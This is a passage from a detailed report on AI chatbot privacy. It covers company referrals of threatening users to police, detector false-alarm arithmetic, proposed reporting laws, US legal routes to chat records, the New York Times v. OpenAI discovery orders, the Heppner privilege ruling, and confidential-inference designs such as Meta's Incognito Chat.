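The public can't yet check what OpenAI's reviewers saw or why they made their decisions. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about the case, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province has separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that the company could have prevented the shooting. That lawsuit could reveal more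 facts. It also gives every provider a reason to report more users, because reporting a harmless person is much less likely to lead to a claim of this size than failing to report someone who goes on to kill.

### The diary in Florida

On September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning, another message mentioned a new gun and a "last chance", according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). The arrest report says that Anthropic's safety systems flagged the messages and, because they were so severe, passed them to human reviewers, who told the police.

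Deputies detained her at home without incident. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that court records list a felony charge filed on September 30, and that the court set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for November 2. The sheriff told a local television station that she had said she used AI like a "diary".

A reviewer would understandably report these messages, because they named a target, mentioned a weapon and hinted that something would happen soon. People do write violent things they don't mean, and a reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether the user is serious, but a deputy who visits can at least ask.

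The criminal charge is harder to justify than the visit. According to TechSpot, Florida's law covers written threats of a mass shooting only if the writer makes them in a way that lets another person view them. A diary in a locked drawer would presumably not qualify. If only Anthropic's reviewers could see the woman's messages, the prosecution may have to argue that the company's monitoring meets this requirement. If a court accepted that argument, almost any threat typed into a monitored chatbot could become a possible crime, even if the user thought nobody would read it.

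Much about the case is unconfirmed. The account of how Anthropic handled the messages comes from the arrest report, which was not yet in the court file when Tom's Hardware checked in early October. Anthropic had not commented publicly by then, so it had not confirmed which systems flagged the chat or whether it used its emergency procedure. The woman's message about a new gun doesn't prove that she had one, and the charge against her doesn't establish guilt. *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (Downing, 2026) describes the conversation in its headline as at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August.

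The two messages came within about a day of each other, so Anthropic needed very little stored text to find them. A company that kept conversations for only a few days could have made the same report. But when a threat develops slowly, a reviewer may need weeks of text to distinguish a plan from an outburst.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so 200 referrals is only about one for every 4.5 million weekly users.

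It is a lot, however, compared with how often governments ask for chats. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Even if every one of those requests concerned a conversation, OpenAI contacted the authorities more than twice as often as they asked it for content. Someone who worries only about court orders may therefore overlook the more common way for a violent message to reach the police.

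These two kinds of disclosure also appear in different places. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but it doesn't count the referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative. A reader could easily take that zero to mean that no chats reached the police in an emergency.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but has published little that would let anyone check. As Rijo points out, the company doesn't say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The figure also doesn't show how many conversations people read to find those 200 cases, or how often the police found no threat. If the number rises next quarter, the cause could be more violence, better detection or greater fear of lawsuits at OpenAI.

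As evidence, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That means he was detained around June 20, so the referral probably isn't one of the 200 from the third quarter. The other story is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

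The referral in the Brazilian case may well have saved a child's life, but it also shows how a referral can mislead. The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators couldn't see whether the farmer or the chatbot had first raised the violent ideas. A company that reports a conversation should send both sides of the relevant part, because one side alone can make a user look more or less dangerous than he is.

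OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It says the reports will cover how well its safeguards work, but it has not committed to publishing bans or referrals by country. The most useful addition would be a count at each stage: how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those a person read, how many OpenAI referred to the police, and what the police found.

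### A hundred attackers among a billion users

Those counts matter because people who plan attacks are so rare that, as with the misuse detector Magnet, most flags would be false alarms. Suppose that an assistant has a billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It finds 99 attackers, but it also flags about 100,000 other people. The share of flagged users who are really planning an attack is:

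99 / (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%

The detector flags about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker, and someone may read the private conversation behind each false flag. These assumptions favor the detector, because many attackers never mention their plans to a chatbot. The example also assumes that the company checks each user only once. If it checked every month and the errors fell on different people each time, it would wrongly flag 1.2 million people in a year.

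Companies can reply that they don't call the police after one flag. They can prioritize the most severe threats, look at the context and review each case several times, and every stage removes more false alarms. Suppose a second automated check of the whole conversation forwards 95% of the attackers but only 5% of the other people. Human reviewers then forward 90% of the remaining attackers and 5% of the others, and investigators forward 90% of the attackers who are left and 10% of the others.

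| After this stage | Attackers remaining | Other people remaining | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Second automated check | 94 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Human review | 85 | 250 | 25% |
| Investigation | 76 | 25 | 75% |

This is a good answer to the fear that the police will visit 100,000 innocent people, since in the example they visit 25. Putting the second automated check before any human review also helps privacy, because staff read about 5,100 conversations instead of all 100,000.

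However, the extra stages raise the number of missed attackers from one, with the detector alone, to 24. Reviewers and investigators dismissed 18 of those 24, so OpenAI's decision in the Tumbler Ridge case is the kind of error that a careful process will sometimes make. A company can catch more attackers by lowering its threshold, but it will then send the police to more people who aren't planning an attack.

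The stages may also remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests, because they all judge much the same text. If the detector flags a thriller writer's notes as a real plan, the second check and a tired reviewer may make the same mistake. The police can check facts that aren't in the chat, such as whether the user owns a gun, but only after the company has given them the user's name.

A false alarm in this example can still be useful, though. Some of the 100,000 people may be threatening a partner or be in a serious crisis without planning an attack, and some of them would benefit from help, but the police are often not the best people to provide it. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin. In April it also said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact it could notify when they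 might need support. A company with several possible responses can act on weaker evidence than one that can only do nothing or call the police.

### Laws that would require reports

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian politicians considered making companies report threats. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said that such a law was possible but that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable". The figures in the table support her. The police would receive about 100,000 names if every flag had to be reported, 335 if the duty began after human review, and 101 if it began after an investigation. The stage at which the duty begins therefore matters more than whether reporting is mandatory.

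The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, also opposes a simple duty to monitor and report private conversations, because of its effects on privacy and constitutional rights. It would prefer rules on how companies design their chatbots and safety systems. Such rules would address the allegation that ChatGPT helped the shooter, which a reporting duty would not.

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and AI chatbots. According to the law firm Torys' summary, *Bill C-34* (2026), chatbot services above a certain size would have to take emergency measures in a crisis and could be fined up to 5% of their worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. The bill had reached only first reading when Torys described it two days later.

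Two of its clauses deal directly with reporting. According to The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Section 51 would require services to refer a conversation to suitable crisis services when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or to harm themselves or others. The article, which opposes these provisions, argues that those crisis services could include the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The effect on a user's privacy depends largely on what "refer" means in practice. A company that gave the nurse a helpline's number would tell nobody about her, but one that sent her chat to the helpline would reveal everything in it.

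Section 58 would require each service to give a new regulator any criteria it has for reporting dangerous users to the police. It allows for a service having none, which suggests that the section does not itself require companies to report anyone. It would still have been useful, because the regulator could have questioned OpenAI's threshold before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

The bill would not generally require companies to search for harmful content, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. But a company can't refer a conversation about planned violence unless something has detected it, so section 51 may require scanning in practice. A classifier could do this without storing every conversation, by checking each message as it arrives and saving only the ones it flags.

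California legislators have considered a similar duty for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the proposed PAUSE Act would require operators to have a system for dealing with "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intention to harm oneself or others.

The existing duty to report child sexual abuse material suggests what a strict duty to report violent threats might do. Under it, OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, hundreds of times its rate of referrals to the police over violence. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can recognise copies of known images, but a violent sentence may be a plan, a joke or a line from a novel, and matching it against a list of known sentences can't settle which. If legislators fined companies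 for missing a threat but not for reporting a harmless user, companies would have reason to send the police every doubtful case, and people with violent thoughts might stop asking for help. A safer law would require a report only after a trained person had found a specific and serious threat, and would make companies publish how often those reports were wrong.

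## How courts and investigators obtain chat records

The easiest way to obtain someone's chats is usually to take them from her phone or computer, regardless of what the company keeps. Investigators need the company's records if she has deleted her copies or if they don't know who she is. In the United States, the police, intelligence agencies and private parties to a lawsuit can all compel the company to disclose them, under different rules.

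### The legal routes in the United States

Suppose a patient is injured during one of the nurse's shifts and sues both her and the hospital. In civil discovery, when each side must give the other its evidence, the patient's lawyer can ask the nurse for her chats about drinking. The request must be relevant and proportionate to the stakes, but no judge needs to approve it in advance. If she deletes the chats once she has reason to expect a lawsuit, the court can penalise her for destroying evidence.

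The lawyer could also send OpenAI a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence that usually doesn't need a judge's approval. OpenAI (2026) says it gives civil litigants only what the law permits and notifies users first where this is legally possible and appropriate. It would probably withhold the text of the chats, because a federal law restricts what online services can give to private litigants.

If sedatives also went missing from the ward, the police could investigate, and they have stronger powers.

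| Route | Who asks | What they must show | What the provider hands over | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil discovery | Either side in a lawsuit | Relevance and proportionality | Usually only account details, unless the provider is itself being sued | Usually |
| Subpoena | Prosecutors, grand juries, some agencies | Relevance to an investigation | Name, payment details, login times, IP addresses | If the provider tells her |
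| Court order | Prosecutors or police, through a judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material | Other metadata | If the provider tells her |
| Search warrant | Prosecutors or police, through a judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Chats, files and memories | If the provider tells her |
| National security letter | The FBI, without a judge | Relevance to a terrorism or spying investigation | Limited information about identity | Rarely |
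| Order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | The government, through a secret court | For someone in the US, probable cause that she works for a foreign power | Chats and metadata | Rarely |

The police can serve a warrant on a provider without telling the nurse, and can ask a judge to forbid the provider from telling her. Anthropic notifies users of government requests unless it believes the law prohibits notifying them or there is an emergency, such as an imminent risk of serious harm.

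Investigators can also stop a provider from deleting data while they prepare their case. Under US law, an agency can require a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and can renew the request once, without showing a judge any evidence. The provider doesn't hand anything over until the agency obtains a subpoena, order or warrant. A 30-day retention period therefore helps the nurse only if the police take more than 30 days to request preservation, which they can do before they have a warrant.

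### A law written for email

The rules on subpoenas, court orders and warrants come mostly from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which also governs emergency disclosures. The Act covers services that let people send and receive messages, and services that store or process data for the public. It generally bars both from giving the contents of communications to private litigants.

A chatbot fits neither description perfectly. The nurse isn't using OpenAI to reach another person, since OpenAI's own system answers her. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message agree to its disclosure, so a company that counted as the recipient could release her words. Storing and processing data describes OpenAI's work better, but the Act protects the contents of such data only if the company may not access them for other purposes. Users might lose that protection if a provider uses their chats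 to train models or choose advertisements. In 2024 a California appeals court accepted a similar argument against Snap and Meta, and the state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the ruling.

In practice, the large providers follow the Act's categories. OpenAI gives search warrants as its example of a demand for content, and its policy for government requests allows disclosure only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. These commitments are useful, but a company's policy is easier to change than a federal law.

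### How often governments ask

The table shows the number of government requests that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported.

| Company | Period | Account details and other metadata | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
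| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose about elevenfold in 18 months, from 13 in late 2024 to 146 in early 2026. ChatGPT's audience grew much more slowly, so the rise is probably mainly due to investigators learning to ask. The numbers are still tiny for a service with around a billion users.

OpenAI usually complies with requests for user data. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and 146 of 224 requests for other records, but only one of ten emergency requests. It disclosed content from just over 80 accounts, and names, payment details or similar information for 307 accounts. The figure quoted in news reports is the one for content.

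Anthropic complied with both requests it received for content, which covered eight accounts, but with only seven of the 20 other requests. It also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts. The trend at Anthropic is harder to judge because its newest report on government requests still covered 2025 when it updated its transparency page in July 2026.

Companies report national security demands only as ranges, because US law forbids exact figures. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic, after a one-year delay, reported between 0 and 99 for 2024, so either company may have received none.

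Some of the resulting evidence is ambiguous. In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged a man with starting a fire that later became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. They cited an image of a burning forest that he had ChatGPT create months earlier, and a question he asked it on the night of the fire about whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Someone who had dropped a cigarette by accident might also ask that question.

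In another case that year, Homeland Security investigators wanted to identify a man they suspected of running child abuse websites. He had described two of his ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent, so they obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on the user who had written them. Investigators usually start with a known person and search for what that person wrote.

### Searching everyone to find one person

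The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution normally requires the police to get a warrant before they search somewhere private. In the 1970s the Supreme Court created a large exception, the third-party doctrine. Under it, people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a bank or telephone company, because they have taken the risk that the company will pass it on. Applied strictly, the doctrine would leave almost every chat unprotected.

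The court has since narrowed it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it required a warrant for days or months of location records from a phone network, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police served Google with a geofence warrant, a demand for information about phones near a crime scene around the time of the crime. The court held by six votes to three that obtaining the location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and Chatrie had opted in to Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

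A court could distinguish chats from the location data in *Chatrie*, because a phone sends its location with little effort from its owner, while the nurse deliberately types her question and sends it to a company. But her words reveal far more than two hours of movements, and asking an assistant for advice has become an ordinary use of a phone. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the police need a warrant for stored emails, even though the email company can read them, and it would be strange for chats to have less protection.

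A warrant requirement wouldn't necessarily prevent bulk searches. Police investigating a theft from a hospital drug cabinet could request every account that had asked how to open one in March. If a billion people used the assistant and one in a million had asked something similar, the company would hand over 1,000 names to help find one thief. A nurse who had forgotten a code might be among them. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence from a comparable search of Google queries because the police had acted in good faith. The majority in *Chatrie* left lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

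Deleting chat text makes such searches harder, but keeping safety scores instead could make some of them easier. If a company stored a drug-misuse score for every account, it could answer a warrant for the highest-scoring accounts with one database query.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The largest known disclosure of chats came from a civil case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that they infringed its copyright by training AI models on its articles. Other news organisations brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work or substituted for it, and they worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence.

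In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the evidence, refused a request to preserve every log, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats users had deleted. OpenAI objected to keeping everything, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still hadn't said whether it would save the deleted chats without an order. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

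According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt. ZDR customers' prompts were also exempt, because OpenAI had no stored copy to preserve. OpenAI did store Enterprise chats, so the court could have included them.

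OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, and lost in June. Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Some users may well have done so, but the order applied equally to people who deleted conversations about their health or marriage, most of whom had no interest in newspaper copyright. Wang had also refused to let an individual ChatGPT user join the case to object.

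OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, after both sides agreed to lift it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, wherever the account users were.

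If the nurse had deleted her question on June 1, 2025, OpenAI's normal schedule would have removed it by July 1. OpenAI still had it that October, when it announced that it would keep storing data from April to September. It said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. The nurse could not have prevented this, because a court can order a company to suspend its promised deletions. If a nurse in Paris had deleted the same question, the order would have stopped covering it, but only after several months.

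### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read logs that OpenAI had never planned to delete. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million with personal details removed. In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

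The sample was drawn at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants could see it but were not allowed to make it public.

Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) sets out Stein's reasoning. Conversations that didn't copy an article could still be relevant to the case because OpenAI argued that its use of the articles was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that depends partly on what the product does and whether it replaces the original. Stein also found no rule requiring the least intrusive method of discovery. Stein considered users adequately protected because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could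 use the material.

OpenAI relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had a weaker privacy interest because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026). This resembles the reasoning that the Supreme Court rejected for location data six months later in *Chatrie*. *Chatrie* doesn't overturn Stein's ruling, because the Fourth Amendment limits the government, not private parties such as a newspaper suing OpenAI. But it does weaken the general idea that people who give data to a company care less who else sees it, as if the nurse's choice to tell OpenAI about her drinking were also a choice to tell the New York Times' lawyers.

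The safeguards reduced the risk but did not remove it. If the sample came from 20 billion conversations, each had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. For someone with n conversations, the chance that the lawyers received at least one is:

P = 1 − (0.999)^n

This is about 39% for a person with 500 conversations. Removing names may not hide who wrote the conversations. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from hers. This was much easier than identifying someone from a random sample of chats would be, because AOL had grouped each person's queries together. But a single long conversation can still describe a person in detail.

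OpenAI says it complied with the order and used access controls designed to stop the publishers from copying or printing irrelevant chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to block copied text.

The best argument for so much disclosure is that the publishers would otherwise have had to trust OpenAI's own search. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish the company, alleging that it had deleted logs and had hidden, over two years, that it had tools to search for their articles. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

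The logs also helped OpenAI. OpenAI said in an October 2026 brief, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, about one in 830,000. Wang was right that the other conversations could matter to the defence. But they mattered mostly for their number, and counting them doesn't require reading a stranger's medical questions. A neutral expert could have run both sides' searches on OpenAI's machines, checked a random sample for errors and released only the matches.

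Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, put some of the blame on OpenAI, arguing in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't have collected so much data. The court could sample two years of conversations only because OpenAI had kept them.

### Why a chatbot is not a lawyer

Privilege is a legal rule that lets someone withhold certain confidential communications, such as those with a lawyer, even if they are relevant evidence. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered whether privilege covers chats with an AI, a question he believed no American court had decided. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out his possible defence after he learned that he was a target of the investigation.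 FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these chats when they searched his home with a warrant. They didn't need Anthropic's copies, so he would not have been helped if Anthropic had kept chats for less time.

Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and he held that this alone defeated the privilege claim. He also found that the chats weren't confidential, because under Anthropic's privacy policy the company collected prompts and responses, trained Claude on them and could disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He cited Stein's order on this point. Because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, Rakoff considered whether Heppner had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and noted that Claude responds that it can't give any. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't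 make them privileged.

A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case. Heppner's claim to this protection failed for much the same reason, since he had acted alone. Rakoff added that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege by sharing that information with Claude and Anthropic.

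The ruling is narrower than some headlines implied. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that Rakoff applied ordinary principles and didn't hold that using AI automatically gives up privilege. Rakoff wrote that the answer might have been different if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, because the AI could then resemble an accountant or other expert working for the lawyer. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* says a business service with stronger confidentiality promises might also be treated differently. It lists *Warner v. Gilbarco* as protecting AI-assisted work product.

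The ruling's reasoning about confidentiality gives a provider's data practices some legal weight. If Anthropic had been unable to read Heppner's chats, or had promised never to train on them or disclose them, Rakoff would have had one less reason to reject the claim, though he would still have rejected it because Claude is not a lawyer.

Some people therefore want a new "AI privilege". In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, Sam Altman argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The idea has some appeal. If the nurse told a therapist about her drinking, US courts would usually protect the conversation, because people need to speak freely to get treatment. If she can't afford a therapist and tells ChatGPT instead, she has no such protection. Fear of disclosure could stop her from asking for help, which would leave both her and her patients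 worse off.

Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Rakoff quotes, objects that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship". Unlike a lawyer, a chatbot has no licence to lose and no professional duty to put the client first, and the company behind it may want to sell advertisements. Legislators could impose similar duties on the company, but it would then have to stop using privileged chats for training or advertising. A privilege without those duties would keep the nurse's words from a court but still let the company profit from them.

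A broad privilege would also hide a lot of evidence. Prosecutors could lose chats in which someone planned a murder, although an exception like the existing one for clients who use a lawyer's help to commit a crime would cover many of these. OpenAI would benefit, because it could cite its users' privilege when a publisher or an injured customer asked for its logs. That is a reason to be wary when a provider proposes the rule, but the nurse's need is still real.

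A more limited law could meet much of that need by requiring a warrant whenever the government wants chats from a provider, and by barring private litigants from reading strangers' conversations unless a search by a neutral party would not be enough. Prosecutors could still get Heppner's chats, and the injured patient's lawyer could still get the nurse's, but OpenAI would probably not have had to hand over the 20 million conversations.

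### When there is nothing to hand over

A company can't produce a record it never made, so an investigator may ask a court to order it to start keeping one. In a 2007 US civil case, a magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a site that helped people find pirated films, to save its visitors' IP addresses and requests. The site had never logged this data, but the judge held that its brief presence in the servers' working memory counted as storage. Prompts sent under ZDR also pass through memory, so another court could order a company to save them, though the May 2025 order did not.

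In a criminal investigation, a wiretap order lets the police collect communications as they happen. It is harder to get than a search warrant because investigators must normally show that other methods have failed or probably would. The order can also require a company to give technical help. In 2003, a federal appeals court refused to let the FBI listen to people through an in-car assistance system because the eavesdropping stopped the system from working for its owner. That objection might not apply to a chatbot, which could keep answering normally while the company copied a user's messages to the police.

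If chats are encrypted, investigators may need the company to build a way around the encryption, and it is still unclear whether a US court can compel a company to weaken its own product. In November 2025 OpenAI said it was developing client-side encryption, which would keep the keys on the user's device and make messages to ChatGPT inaccessible even to OpenAI. The police could ask a court to order OpenAI to alter the app so that it sent them a copy of the messages. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Shortly afterwards, a judge in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case. Apple refused to comply with the first order, and the FBI found another way into the phone before an appeal could settle the matter.

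British law is more explicit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can issue a technical capability notice requiring a communications company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company is not allowed to reveal that it exists. The Act defines communications companies broadly enough that it might cover those that run chatbots. In early 2025, news outlets revealed that the government had issued Apple a notice demanding access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple withdrew the strongest form of that encryption from British users rather than build a way to bypass it.

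The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation has made existing data easier to obtain. Since August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order a covered provider in another to hand over data it already has within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation does not require providers to decrypt anything, though member states have their own surveillance laws. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court but binds all EU members, ruled against Russia for requiring a messaging service to be able to decrypt its users' chats. The court objected that this would weaken encryption for everyone, not only for suspects.

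Providers of confidential inference would face the same kind of pressure. A provider can't read prompts inside the sealed hardware, but it usually writes the software that runs there, so a court could order it to install a version that keeps copies. Attestation may let users' devices detect the change. Even if nobody noticed, the new version could record only what people wrote after it was installed, so an order the police obtained in November would not recover the question the nurse asked in October.

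## Confidential inference: running the model where the company cannot look

An ordinary chatbot encrypts the nurse's question only on its way to the company's servers. Software there decrypts it, and her privacy then depends on the company's rules about who may read it. Confidential inference keeps the text encrypted until it is inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor. Apple and Google already used it for some phone features when Meta announced Incognito Chat in May 2026. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) calls Meta's launch the most significant structural move in consumer chatbot privacy in two years, because it covers whole chatbot conversations on a service that billions of people use.

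### From the phone to the model and back

Suppose the nurse uses Incognito Chat to ask her question about drinking. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes what happens to it.

Her phone first has to establish what software the server is running. When the server starts, its AMD processor computes a hash of the software, a short code that would be different if even one character of the software were different. When her phone connects, the TEE creates a new public and private key pair. The processor then signs a report that covers the hash, the public key and a random number the phone just sent.

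The phone uses an AMD key built into WhatsApp to check that a genuine AMD chip signed the report and that the chip has recent security updates. It also checks the random number, since an attacker could otherwise reuse an old report. Finally, it checks that a public log lists the software and that Meta hasn't withdrawn that version. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

If the checks succeed, the phone and the TEE agree on a temporary key for the session. Meta's other machines relay the messages but can't read them, because the signed report ties the connection to a private key that exists only inside the TEE.

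The phone encrypts the nurse's question and sends it. Software in the TEE decrypts it and passes it over another encrypted link to a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a large model's calculations. The GPU has already passed its own attestation. The model works on readable text, so the protection doesn't make its answers worse.

The answer returns the same way, and the TEE's software has no database to save the exchange in. Meta's servers don't keep the chat after each request, so if the nurse sends a second message, her phone has to send the earlier conversation again. By default, the messages also disappear from her phone.

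An assistant can instead encrypt stored chats with a key that only the user holds. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the messaging app Signal, created a chatbot called Confer that does this. It derives the key from a passkey, a login credential that the user's device protects, so the company can't read the chat history it stores.

Ordinary WhatsApp messages between two people have stronger protection than Incognito Chat, because only those people's devices can decrypt them. In Incognito Chat, as Christakis and Swire explain, one end of the encrypted connection is inside Meta's data centre, so the nurse depends on the chip, the software in the TEE and the outside companies that help run the system.

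### How to stop a company from singling someone out

A company that wanted to read one person's chats could tamper with a single server and send only her requests to it. Anonymous routing makes this much harder by hiding who is asking when the system chooses a server.

The nurse's phone first gets a token showing that it belongs to a real WhatsApp user. The cryptography is designed so that Meta can't tell whose token it is when the phone later uses it. The phone then connects through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, which can see her IP address but can't read the request. Meta's gateway, which picks a server for the request, receives the token but not her IP address or identity.

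Suppose an attacker controls one of 1,000 servers and the system assigns chats at random. Each of the nurse's chats has a 0.1% chance of reaching that server. If she has 100 chats, the attacker has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. To be fairly sure of seeing a particular chat, the attacker would have to control most of the servers.

This anonymity depends on Meta and the relay not sharing what they know, according to Christakis and Swire's account of NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). The report assessed an earlier WhatsApp feature that summarises messages and is built on the same system. Meta could also identify the nurse if it gave her phone a different encryption key from everyone else's. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, rated this kind of problem medium severity. Fastly now distributes the keys to all users, so Meta can't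 easily give one person a special key.

For some features, the phone also stops using the relay once the system has chosen a server, so Meta may then see the user's IP address. Meta says it protects these users from targeting by choosing later connections at random and limiting retries. That makes it hard to steer the nurse to a particular server, but it doesn't hide that she is using the service.

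Routing can't help if Meta changes the software on every server. The public log is meant to expose that. Cloudflare, a separate company, records the hash of each approved version, and phones refuse to connect to servers running software that isn't in the log. To run a version that copied chats, Meta would have to leave a record of it with Cloudflare.

Someone still has to examine the program behind a log entry to tell whether it is safe. Meta promises to release its programs to eligible researchers, but it may delay a version containing a confidential security fix, typically for up to 90 days. Since Meta normally updates the base software every week, a harmful version could be deployed and replaced before outsiders examined it. Their examination would provide evidence of what happened, but only after the nurse's chat had leaked.

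Users also have to trust Cloudflare to keep the log honestly. In some public logs, a mathematical structure links all the entries, so outsiders can tell if anyone removes one. Meta describes its own as a simple log maintained by a third party.

### Four systems compared

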